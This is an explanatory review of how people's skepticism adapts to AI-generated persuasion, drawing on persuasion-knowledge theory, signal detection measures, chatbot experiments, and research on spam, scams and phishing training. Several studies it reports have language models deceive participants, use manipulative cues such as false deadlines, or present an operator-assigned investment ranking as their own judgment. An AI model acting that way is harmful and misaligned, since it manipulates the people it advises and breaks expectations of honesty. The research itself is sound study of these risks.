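# How People's Skepticism Adapts to AI-Generated Persuasion

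## What skepticism is and how it is measured

Persuasion is communication meant to change what someone believes, wants or does. It includes advertisements, sermons and election leaflets, as well as a friend's advice or a swindler's phone call. People have always had some defenses against it. They skip the advertisement, wonder who paid for the leaflet, or hang up on the swindler. In the past few years, they have also had to deal with persuasion by large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can write a persuasive message or carry on a persuasive conversation at almost no cost. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found them more persuasive in text chats than champion debaters. It is unclear whether the habits people formed against human persuaders will work against AI, or how soon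 they will form better ones.

### Persuasion, manipulation and skepticism

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. This definition excludes force but includes both honest argument and trickery, which is convenient because persuaders often mix the two.

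Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or by bypassing their judgment. A chatbot that invents a clinical trial to sell a supplement is deceiving the customer. A ten-minute countdown on the offer bypasses judgment by pushing the customer to buy before thinking it over. This definition applies whether or not the chatbot has intentions, which philosophers still dispute. Other cases are harder to classify. For example, a chatbot might list ten true facts in favor of a policy and omit the three that count against it. Jones and Bergen cite the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between manipulation and other persuasion, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, describes the distinction as contentious among researchers.

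The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counts the attempt itself as a harm, whether or not it succeeds, and measures the attempt and its effect separately. Its nine studies tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue (such as an appeal to fear or guilt, or a false deadline) when the researchers had told it to use such cues. When they had given it only a hidden goal, 8.8% did. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds. The number of manipulative cues in a conversation is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive it will be.

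Skepticism is a general readiness to doubt or reject messages, whether or not they deserve it. Discernment is the ability to reject misleading messages while accepting sound ones. People often recommend skepticism when they want discernment. Someone who distrusts every phone call is quite safe from telephone fraud, but will also ignore the bank when it calls about a stolen card.

People do not necessarily start out gullible. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries judged the accuracy of news items. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at identifying false news than true news, so their errors leaned toward doubt. These results come from rating headlines in online surveys and may not carry over to a ten-minute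 conversation with a chatbot that can respond to each objection.

### Cheap persuasion and defense lag

Defense lag is the time between when a new persuasion method spreads and when its audience develops an effective defense. Cheap machine-written persuasion could lengthen this lag or make it more harmful.

One reason is volume. Jones and Bergen point out that the speed and low price of machine writing could expose people to far more persuasive material, and they cite the worry that falling costs will draw new actors into influence campaigns. The other is how fast the persuader can change. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk politics with various models. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. A campaign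 can rewrite an instruction in a minute, try several versions and keep whichever works best. The audience has to learn from its encounters, often without ever finding out how they turned out.

A message that is cheap to write still has to reach people. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) treat persuasion as two steps, in which a person must receive a message before they can accept it. Including the cost of reaching voters, they estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but they judged the chatbot much harder to use on a large scale. The *International AI Safety Report* found little systematic evidence, as of early 2026, that AI manipulation was widespread outside the laboratory or that it worked better than human-written material in real-world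 use. So a lag in adaptation may exist without having done much damage yet. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) predicts that some adaptation to AI will happen by default, but that enough of it will take deliberate action and considerable investment.

### Measuring how far a message moves people

A typical persuasion experiment starts by asking participants how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign some of them to the persuader and the rest to a control group, which gets no persuasion. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Suppose the persuaded group's average rises from 50 to 62 while the control group's rises from 50 to 52. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups at the end, 10 points. Without a control group, the researchers would have attributed all 12 points to the persuader, including 2 that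 came from something else, perhaps from thinking about the question twice.

The meaning of a measured shift depends on what the control group did. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so the shift captures the whole effect of the persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group printed-style cards that argued mostly for one side, so their results show what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading, which is a harder test. On health questions, the chatbot without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view that people already leaned toward.

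"Percentage points" can also refer to different things. A 10-point average shift on an agreement scale might mean that everybody moved by 10, or that one person in ten swung from one end to the other. Chen and colleagues reported both average ratings and the share of people who supported a policy at all. In their first study, that share rose by about 13 points with the chatbot, which is not the same as a 13-point rise in average agreement. The *International AI Safety Report* lists shifts in belief in the same table of effect sizes as a 40-point rise in the rate of errors people made on a task. Ranking such figures against each other would be a mistake.

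People's judgments of how persuasive a message is rarely match its effect on opinions, as Chen and colleagues note, so it is better to measure behavior. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave about 21 pence more than the control group.

When a question has a right answer, researchers can measure a compliance rate, which is how often people do what the persuader wants. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz with two options per question. A persuader in a chat window pushed them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. When the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, people went along with 88.6%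 of the truthful pushes and 45.7% of the deceptive ones. Because many people would have picked the right answer anyway, another group took the quiz without a persuader.

All these figures describe effects in the minutes after a message, and the lasting effect is usually much smaller. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In the 2026 follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. People may simply have forgotten the conversation, so this fading isn't evidence that they became skeptical of it. The immediate effect is also enough for some decisions, such as donating on the day, even though the researchers could detect no effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

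### Telling suspicion from discernment

A smaller persuasive effect is also ambiguous because it could mean that people have learned to recognize bad messages or that they now distrust all messages. Researchers can use signal detection theory to distinguish between these explanations.

Skepticism can be modeled by assuming that a reader finds each message suspicious to some degree. The suspicion levels of honest messages form a bell curve, and so do those of manipulative messages. Manipulative messages seem more suspicious on average, but the curves overlap, so some honest messages seem more suspicious than some manipulative ones. The reader rejects every message above a certain level of suspicion, called the criterion. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and it measures discernment.

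Nobody can see the curves directly, but two rates are enough to work out the distance. A hit is the rejection of a manipulative message. A false alarm is the rejection of an honest one. Then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half gives a z of 0, 60% gives 0.25, and 80% gives 0.84; the values for 40% and 20% are the same with a minus sign.

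An audience that rejects 60 of 100 manipulative messages and 20 of 100 honest ones has a d′ of about 1.1 (0.25 + 0.84). It might come to reject 80 of the manipulative messages in two ways.

| Audience | Manipulative messages rejected | Honest messages rejected | d′ | Criterion (standard deviations above the average honest message) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.10 | 0.84 |
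| After a scare | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| After learning to discern | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.68 | 0.84 |

After the scare, people catch 20 more manipulative messages and throw away 20 more honest ones. They tell the two apart just as well as before, but their criterion is lower. In the last row, the criterion is unchanged, but manipulative messages look more suspicious to people than before. A lower criterion can still help if enough of the messages people receive are manipulative, but it doesn't improve their judgment.

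If an experiment showed people only manipulative messages, researchers would count 80 rejections in both cases and conclude that the two were equally successful. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng therefore ask, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, that every test include true items as well as false ones. They also describe a study in which American partisans were more reluctant to share news than to call it true, but did no better than chance at separating true news from false when deciding what to share.

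Even with both kinds of message, subtracting one rejection count from the other can mislead. The audience in the first row rejects 40 more manipulative messages than honest ones. If it grew warier and rejected 95 manipulative messages and 71 honest ones, the gap would shrink to 24, though d′ would still be about 1.1. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, showed the same problem with seven-point ratings. When they held discernment fixed and changed only how the imaginary raters used the scale, the gap between average ratings of true and false news went from 1.0 to 2.2. Pfänder and Altay relied on average ratings of this kind, but they also used signal detection measures to check the studies for which they had raw data, and their main findings held.

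A d′ score describes how well people distinguish one particular pair of categories. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, and a person could do that well but still be unable to tell an honest AI from a manipulative one. Similarly, true and false headlines are only a stand-in for honest and manipulative messages, since true facts can mislead. d′ also reflects anything that helps people choose correctly, including what they already knew. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers resisted 54.3% of Claude's deceptive persuasion attempts and 11.4% of its truthful ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3, but some of that comes from already knowing the answers.

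The criterion also varies with the message. Gawronski and colleagues report that people accept news more readily when it fits their beliefs, so a manipulator who takes the recipient's side has less suspicion to overcome.

### Where a defense can act

A persuasive message has to get through several stages, and people can stop it at any of four points.

1. Before contact. A spam filter, a blocked number or a habit of not answering strangers keeps the message away altogether. Most laboratory experiments miss this, because they pay people to read.
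2. On recognizing the attempt. The recipient notices that someone is after something, or that a machine wrote the text, or has had a warning. This draws on persuasion knowledge, meaning what people believe about persuaders' motives and tactics and about how to cope with them.
3. While judging the content. The recipient checks a claim, argues back, or spots a trick from an earlier lesson.
4. After experience of the source. Someone who has caught a source misleading them can discount what it offers next. That requires finding out what the truth was, which a quiz can arrange and ordinary life often does not.

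Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, classify resistance by what people do and why. They link contesting a message mainly to fear of deception, and biased processing mostly to reluctance to change. Resistance that comes from reluctance to change can block a sound argument as easily as a manipulative one. People who never open a message can't be persuaded by it, but the earlier people resist, the less of the message they have seen and the more honest messages they are likely to reject.

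## How people recognize a persuasion attempt

People usually have to notice a persuasion attempt to resist it. Most research on how they notice it builds on *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994). Friestad and Wright, who studied consumers, examined what the targets of persuasion know about it and how they use that knowledge, whereas earlier theories had focused on the persuader and on which messages work.

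### Three kinds of knowledge

Someone shopping for a used car draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about the product, such as engines, mileage and going prices. Agent knowledge is about the persuader, such as whether the seller works on commission or the dealership has a good reputation. Persuasion knowledge is about persuasion itself, including why a tactic works and whether it is fair. A shopper with some persuasion knowledge suspects that "another buyer is coming at four" is just something sellers say to hurry people.

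Knowledge of a product can make up for a lack of knowledge about persuasion tactics, and vice versa. A mechanic buying a used car hardly needs to think about the seller's tactics, because he can inspect the engine himself. A buyer who can't tell a good engine from a bad one has to rely more on judging the seller. Many people who ask a chatbot for advice are like the second buyer, since they tend to ask about things they don't already know.

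The shopper also sees only part of what the seller is doing. In a restatement of the model, Nielsen, Bellger and Siems distinguish the persuasion attempt, which may consist of many messages over time, from the persuasion episode, the part the target can observe. With a chatbot, the episode is the conversation. The operator's instructions to the chatbot are part of the attempt, and the user normally doesn't see them.

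### From noticing to coping

Recognizing a persuasion attempt takes more than noticing what the seller says. Suppose a seller compliments a shopper's taste. The shopper hears the compliment and at some point connects it with the seller's wish to make a sale. The shopper then sees the same words as a tactic and responds to them as a move in a negotiation, which Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning. Coping is whatever the shopper does next to stay in control and get what they came for.

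Coping might mean walking out, bargaining harder, or buying the car anyway because the price is good. Nielsen and colleagues stress that it need not be negative. So the model doesn't strictly predict that recognition leads to resistance, although people who use it often assume so. The model also doesn't require people to be right about what is a persuasion attempt. A shopper who mistakes a sincere compliment for a sales trick goes through the same change of meaning, so persuasion knowledge can increase general skepticism as well as discernment.

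HKUST (2013), a Hong Kong university, summarizes a study in which Juliano Laran, Amy Dalton and Eduardo Andrade compared how consumers respond to brands and slogans. People tended to resist slogans, which they saw as blatant persuasion, but they saw a brand as simply part of the product. Brands and slogans had opposite effects on behavior, and the Walmart slogan "Save money. Live better" made people spend more. This resistance hardly shows good judgment, because the slogan still influenced how much people spent.

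### Why the knowledge comes late

Friestad and Wright hold that people build persuasion knowledge throughout their lives. Children have less of it than adults, and adults keep learning as marketers introduce new tactics. Some of this knowledge comes from personal experience, but much of it comes from other people, through parents' advice, news stories and jokes about salespeople. A tactic can therefore become widely known in a culture even if most people there never fell for it.

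This theory implies that people's defenses lag behind new forms of persuasion, because a new format lacks the features they have learned to associate with selling. When influencers first posted paid recommendations on social media, many followers took them for a friend's advice and only later learned to recognize them as advertising. The theory also implies that findings about what persuades people can go out of date as audiences learn. For example, an experiment on AI persuasion run in 2026 tests people who have had only a few years' practice with chatbots, so its results may not hold for more experienced users.

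Native advertising, paid content that imitates the articles around it, let researchers study how people respond to an unfamiliar format. Wojdynski and Evans (2016) reported that few readers recognized it as advertising, even with a disclosure on the page. In *Persuasion Knowledge in an Evolving Media Landscape*, Isaac and Calder (2023) argue that to recognize such content, people need to know not only marketers' goals and tactics but also how marketing works in that medium (for example, that a news site may sell space among its articles). They add that something in the situation has to bring that knowledge to mind.

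A disclosure can help some readers recognize a persuasion attempt. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers covering 57 data sets. Disclosing that content was sponsored made people more likely to recognize it as advertising and to resist it, and it lowered their opinion of the brand. Readers who recognize native advertising tend to resist it, so their defenses seem to fail mainly because many never realize that they are looking at an advertisement.

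Cultural learning may be harder with AI. Millions of people saw the same television commercials and could make fun of them together. Chatbot conversations are private and each one is different, so people have less in common to discuss, apart from patterns that recur across many conversations, such as the models' repetitive rhetoric.

### Having the knowledge and using it

People who know about persuasion don't always apply what they know. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) studied when they do, using a salesperson who flattered a customer. The flattery came either before the purchase, when the motive was easy to guess, or afterwards, when there seemed to be nothing left to sell. Some participants played the customer and had a purchase to think about, while others only observed.

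When the flattery came before the purchase, both customers and observers became suspicious and thought the salesperson less sincere. When it came afterwards, the observers were still suspicious, but the customers were more inclined to take it at face value. Campbell and Kirmani attribute this difference to mental load. People automatically form a first impression, such as that the salesperson is nice, but have to make an effort to correct it by considering the salesperson's motive to sell. A busy customer makes that effort only if the motive comes readily to mind.

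In a further test, they used a task unrelated to shopping to prompt customers to think about ulterior motives. This made the customers more suspicious of the salesperson, but prompting them to think about persuasion tactics in general did not. People can know persuasion tactics well and still not think of them when nothing suggests that anyone is selling.

There are two reasons for caution about these results. Observers have no stake in the purchase, so it may be easier for them to be suspicious, and their extra suspicion doesn't necessarily mean they were better judges. The experiments also measured how sincere the salesperson seemed rather than whether anyone would buy.

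Some people suspect manipulation more readily than others, at least when the signs are ambiguous. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on making gains. The two groups judged a brand alike when manipulative intent was obvious and when nothing hinted at it, but the loss-focused group was warier when the signs were ambiguous. When prompted to suspect manipulation, the gain-focused group reacted in much the same way. *Exploring how consumers cope with online behavioral advertising*, a survey of 442 people about advertising that tracks what they do online, found only an indirect association between persuasion knowledge and coping.

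A person talking to a chatbot is like the busy customer because they are occupied with reading, composing replies and thinking about their own problem. The chatbot also appears to be a helper with nothing to sell, and any motive belongs to whoever wrote its instructions.

Agent knowledge is also patchy. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that people hold very different ideas of what a chatbot is, so the same reply can strike one user as expert and another as a corporate script. They draw on transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed it as naive, and one complained that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". These participants resisted an attempt to correct false beliefs because they doubted the chatbot's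 competence.

### Whether recognition leads to resistance

*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi, covers more than 25 years of research on the persuasion knowledge model. Most studies found that persuasion knowledge makes people cope more actively with persuasion attempts and think less of what the marketer did, but the findings varied considerably.

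Some of the apparent link to resistance may come from how researchers run their experiments. Isaac and Grayson point out in *Priming Skepticism* that many studies get participants thinking about persuasion by showing them material that focuses on skepticism. This brings to mind only the tactics they distrust. People also know of tactics they have reason to trust, such as a free trial, which is risky for a company to offer if its product is bad.

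The same two researchers had tested this in four studies published in 2017 and found that when a persuader used a credible tactic, thinking about persuasion made people find the persuader more credible. This is closer to discernment than to skepticism, because the same knowledge lowers trust in one tactic and raises it in another. Manipulators can also imitate credible tactics. A chatbot, for example, can easily quote figures and concede a point to the other side, and people tend to associate both with honesty.

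A tactic can work on people even when they see through it. HKUST (2010) describes a study by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta in which customers knew that blatant flattery was insincere but still came to view the flatterer more favorably in the long term. Chan and Sengupta note that people have a basic desire to believe good things about themselves. Knowing the motive for a compliment evidently doesn't cancel that desire.

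### Recognition without resistance in AI advice

Personalization is a useful test of the model because it works well and is often easy to spot. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) reviewed 53 experiments and found that personalized advertising generally persuades better than generic advertising. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) studied personalization by an AI adviser.

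The study's 240 participants were American adults who had invested in stocks. They ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, using cards with real market data and arguments for and against each company. They then discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes and ranked the companies again. The researchers had assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings in rotation and told it to present that ranking as its own judgment. Participants learned this only at the end. There was no correct ranking, so changing their minds was not a mistake.

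In every conversation, the chatbot followed the same six stages of argument and used the same facts. It conceded that the companies it ranked lower had strengths, and it reminded people that the decision was theirs. The researchers varied two kinds of personalization independently, with 60 people in each of the four combinations. One kind matched the chatbot's tone to the participant's personality. The other related the chatbot's arguments to the participant's life, using answers from an earlier questionnaire on topics such as their job, income, household and values.

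Matching the tone had no clear effect on decisions. Tying the arguments to people's lives did, as these averages from Rahman and colleagues show:

| Measure | Arguments not tied to the person's life | Arguments tied to the person's life |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Movement toward the chatbot's ranking (at most 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Shift in likelihood of investing, toward the chatbot's ranking (at most 200) | 27.4 | 27.6 |
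| Noticed tailoring to their situation (1–7) | 3.39 | 5.57 |
| Felt influenced (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the chatbot's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Moral trust in the chatbot (0–7) | 4.98 | 5.05 |
| Liked the chatbot (1–5) | 4.19 | 4.00 |

People noticed the tailoring, said that the chatbot had influenced them, and moved their rankings of the companies further toward the chatbot's. The researchers measured this movement by adding up how many places closer each company ended to its position in the chatbot's ranking, so swapping two neighbors to match it scores 2. They detected no change in how people rated the chatbot's quality, intelligence or trustworthiness. People liked the chatbot slightly less, but this may be chance, and the study was too small to tell.

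The shift in the third row comes from participants' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely they were to invest in each company. It is the change for the chatbot's top choice minus the change for its bottom choice, and it was practically the same in both groups. So tailoring changed how people ranked the companies but had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest in them. Of the people who got neither kind of personalization, 26.7% changed their ranking. Some of them may simply have had second thoughts, which the experiment can't rule out because no group ranked the companies twice without a chatbot.

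The evidence about recognition is limited because the researchers asked about tailoring only after people had ranked the companies again, so some may not have thought about it until asked. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to notice or not notice. People who noticed the tailoring still changed their rankings, but they might have changed them more if they hadn't noticed.

People noticed that the chatbot mentioned their job and income, which fits the first step of the Persuasion Knowledge Model. There is no sign of the next step, the change of meaning, in which they would come to see those mentions as a tactic. If they had, one might expect them to trust the chatbot less, just as Campbell and Kirmani's participants found the flatterer less sincere. They may have taken the tailoring for good service, since a human financial adviser also asks about income. Or they may have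 recognized a tactic and considered it fair, in which case following the advice was a form of coping. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and the model allows for both, but the results don't support the common assumption that people who notice a tactic will resist it.

Participants also lacked a piece of agent knowledge. They could tell that the chatbot was using their personal details, but they didn't know that someone had picked its ranking in advance. Campbell and Kirmani's results suggest that suspicion depends on thinking of a motive, and these participants had none in mind. Telling people about possible motives may help. In Orchinik and Rand's (2026) *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a warning that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy cut belief change by about half in political conversations.

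Rahman and colleagues offer another argument that skepticism doesn't amount to resistance. The participants who disagreed most with the chatbot at the start moved furthest toward it, even though they were less inclined to think it was right. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people who already agreed with the chatbot had no room to move closer. When the researchers measured movement as a share of the room available, people who started further away appeared neither harder nor easier to move.

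Participants' knowledge of the topic may have protected them better. Among those who described themselves as advanced or expert investors, 38.6% changed their ranking, compared with 52.0% of the rest. The gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. If it is real, the more experienced investors may have been better able to judge the chatbot's argument. Distrust doesn't explain the gap, because they gave the chatbot higher ratings for moral trust.

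## What spam and phishing taught their recipients

Email users have faced cheap, automated persuasion for longer than any other audience. Sending one more email cost almost nothing long before chatbots existed. Spam is unsolicited bulk email, much of it advertising. Phishing is email that impersonates a trusted sender, such as a bank or an employer, to trick the recipient into clicking a link, opening a file or typing in a password. If exposure to cheap persuasion were enough to teach people good defenses, email users should have learned them by now.

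### What a million spam messages earn

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam without their owners' knowledge, and changed the links in some of the messages to lead to harmless copies of the advertised sites. One of the three campaigns they studied sold medicines. The other two offered electronic postcards, and running the postcard program would normally have added the recipient's computer to the network.

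| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases, or runs of the program | 28 | 316 | 225 |

The pharmacy made one sale for every 12.4 million messages. Its 28 sales in 26 days would have brought in $2,731.88, while sending the messages would have cost more than $25,000 at the going rate of a little under $80 per million. Storm kept sending them anyway, so Kanich and colleagues suspected that its owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and didn't pay the going rate. The researchers had access to only about 1.5% of the network. By extrapolating, which they admitted was risky, they estimated the whole campaign's revenue at about $3.5 million a year,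 so a spammer can apparently make a living even when almost all recipients ignore the messages.

Visitors were more careful with their money than with their computers. About one in 376 pharmacy visitors tried to buy something, while one in 12 postcard visitors ran the program. Being asked to pay may make people more careful than being offered a free postcard does, though some of the pharmacy's visitors were probably just curious.

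### Filters or skepticism?

These figures overstate how well email users resisted spam, because most of the messages never reached anybody. Mail servers accepted only about a quarter of them, and filters then moved many of those to junk folders. Kanich and colleagues added their own test accounts to the spammers' address lists. Of every 100,000 pharmacy messages sent to these accounts, about 7 reached the inbox at Gmail, 2 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. About 131 got past the commercial filter at the researchers' own department.

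Any estimate of people's skepticism depends on how many messages reached inboxes overall, which nobody knows. If all 82.7 million accepted messages had reached an inbox, one in about 7,900 would have led to a visit. If every mailbox had been as well protected as the department's, only about 455,000 would have arrived, and one in 43 would have led to a visit. That is close to the 2.15% response rate that the direct mail industry reported. So the same 10,522 visits could have come from a very wary public, or from one that responded to spam about as often as to direct mail.

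The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Response rates were highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria and lowest in the United States. Kanich and colleagues attributed most of the variation to the quality of spam filtering and to how much people had learned about spam, but their data couldn't separate the two.

Filters also adapt faster than people. Of the hijacked computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist of spam sources, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any spam to send. For those it added later, the median delay, or defense lag, was an hour and a half. The list's operators could learn from spam sent to trap addresses anywhere, while a person learns only from their own inbox. Spammers and filters adapted to each other with little involvement from recipients. Blacklists pushed spammers to send through other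 people's computers, and filters that read the text pushed them to vary the wording of every message.

### Why some scams are easy to spot

Recipients did learn to laugh at the email from Nigeria offering a share of a stolen fortune. Scammers could claim to be from anywhere, yet they kept saying Nigeria. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) argues that the absurdity helps them. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains that the largest part of the work in such a scam is dealing with the people who answer the first email. Some of them later realize what is going on and drop out without paying, after the scammer has spent time on them.

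Suppose a scammer emails a million people, 100 of whom could be talked into paying $1,000 each. Each reply costs the scammer $20 in working time. A believable email draws replies from 80 of those 100 people and from 10,000 others who will never pay. A ridiculous email draws replies from 50 of the 100 and from 500 of the others.

| | Believable email | Ridiculous email |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $80,000 | $50,000 |
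| Cost of handling replies at $20 each | $201,600 | $11,000 |
| Profit or loss | −$121,600 | +$39,000 |
| Cost of handling replies at $0.50 each | $5,040 | $275 |
| Profit or loss | +$74,960 | +$49,725 |

At $20 a reply, the ridiculous email loses the scammer 30 victims but avoids 9,500 pointless conversations. Herley treats this as a classification problem like the one readers face, with the scammer trying to tell potential victims from everyone else and avoid false alarms. The email separates the two groups because only the most credulous people answer it. The problem gets harder as potential victims get rarer. If only 10 people in the million would ever pay, and half of them answered, even the ridiculous email would lose about $5,000. Herley calculates that a tenfold drop in the density of potential victims can cut the number a scammer finds by a factor of a thousand.

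This economic model doesn't prove that scammers think this way. If it is right, though, the people who laugh at the email have learned to recognize a message that the scammer never needed them to believe. They may be no better at recognizing one written to convince them. In the example in the bottom half of the table, the believable email earns more once a reply costs less than about $3. If chatbots brought the cost that low, the best-known warning sign of email fraud could disappear.

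### Training employees to spot phishing

Employers have tried to teach staff to recognize phishing, which exposure alone did not do. In embedded training, a company sends its staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks sees a page explaining the mistake. In theory, this is close to ideal for learning because it happens in people's real inboxes, recurs regularly, and gives immediate, correct feedback.

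*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested whether showing people a training page when they fall for a fake phishing email makes them more careful. Over 15 months, 14,733 employees of a large company each received eight such emails, and the company randomly chose half of the employees to see the page whenever they fell for one. Those in the training half clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks) and the others on about 5.2% (3,087 clicks), so the training seems to have made people slightly more likely to click. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% took it to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Feeling protected may have made them less careful, but only 151 people completed the questionnaire.

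A trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, found slightly better results for training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months. Employees who clicked saw one of four kinds of lesson or, if they were in the control group, an error page that didn't mention phishing. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

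The choice of email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password caught 1.8% of recipients, and one about a change to the vacation policy caught 30.8%. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked at least once, and by the end of the eight months 56% had. Hundreds of people who had avoided seven fake emails fell for the eighth. The hospital's compulsory annual security course didn't seem to help either, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who were overdue.

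One reason for the small effect is that people completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who started one but didn't finish. For lessons that were just a page of text, each additional one completed was associated with about 18.5% higher odds of failing. Neither figure isolates the lessons' effect, because people chose whether to finish, and only those who kept failing could complete several.

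Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, trained employees of an American financial technology firm before testing them with one fake phishing email. The training was either a video course or the same course with exercises. Neither version had a statistically significant effect on clicking or reporting among the 12,511 people who took part. However, the untrained group had only 462 people. Around one person in ten clicked, so chance alone could move that group's click rate by almost three percentage points either way, and the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the hospital's.

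### Why some trials find more benefit

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), in which about 1,300 employees of a European holding company received a total of more than 13,000 fake phishing emails during 2024. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January, before the courses began, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

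Making people finish the lesson may well have helped, given how few of the hospital's employees did so by choice. But Tóth and colleagues don't describe an untrained group, so it's hard to tell how much of the fall the training caused. Failure rates for their 31 email templates ranged from 0% to 36%, about as widely as the hospital's did, so a run of easier emails late in the year would have lowered the failure rate even if nobody had learned anything. Ho and colleagues give this as a reason for phishing tests to include an untrained control group.

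Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who failed once never failed again. This is not strong evidence of learning, because most of them would not have failed again even without it. If ten emails had each caught a random 5.1% of employees, the average failure rate, about 78% of those caught would have been caught only once. The reported figure is lower, presumably because some people are more prone to clicking than others.

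Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, tried to separate lasting differences between people from the effect of clicking and seeing the lesson. They analyzed the records of 19,341 university employees who received fake phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap came from those lasting differences. After adjusting for them, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

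The increase was larger when the next email used similar persuasive cues, the opposite of what we would expect if people had learned to recognize them. It largely disappeared when the lesson appealed to emotion or mental shortcuts, or explicitly urged people to report suspicious emails. Lessons that pointed out the email's suspicious details made the increase slightly larger. Hydari and colleagues suspect that clicking without consequences can embolden people. Their data are observational, so the evidence is weaker than a randomized trial's, but their explanation fits the feeling of safety that some employees reported in the first trial.

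Trials also disagree because they measure different outcomes and differ in size. The poster *Does Phishing Training Work?*, which seems to describe an earlier stage of the financial technology trial with about 4,000 employees, states that interactive training raised reporting by 37%. The full trial found no significant effect. Laboratory studies tend to have more positive results, but their volunteers sometimes spend 15 minutes on material that employees close within seconds. Gains from training also fade, and Ho and colleagues cite studies in which they were gone after one to five months.

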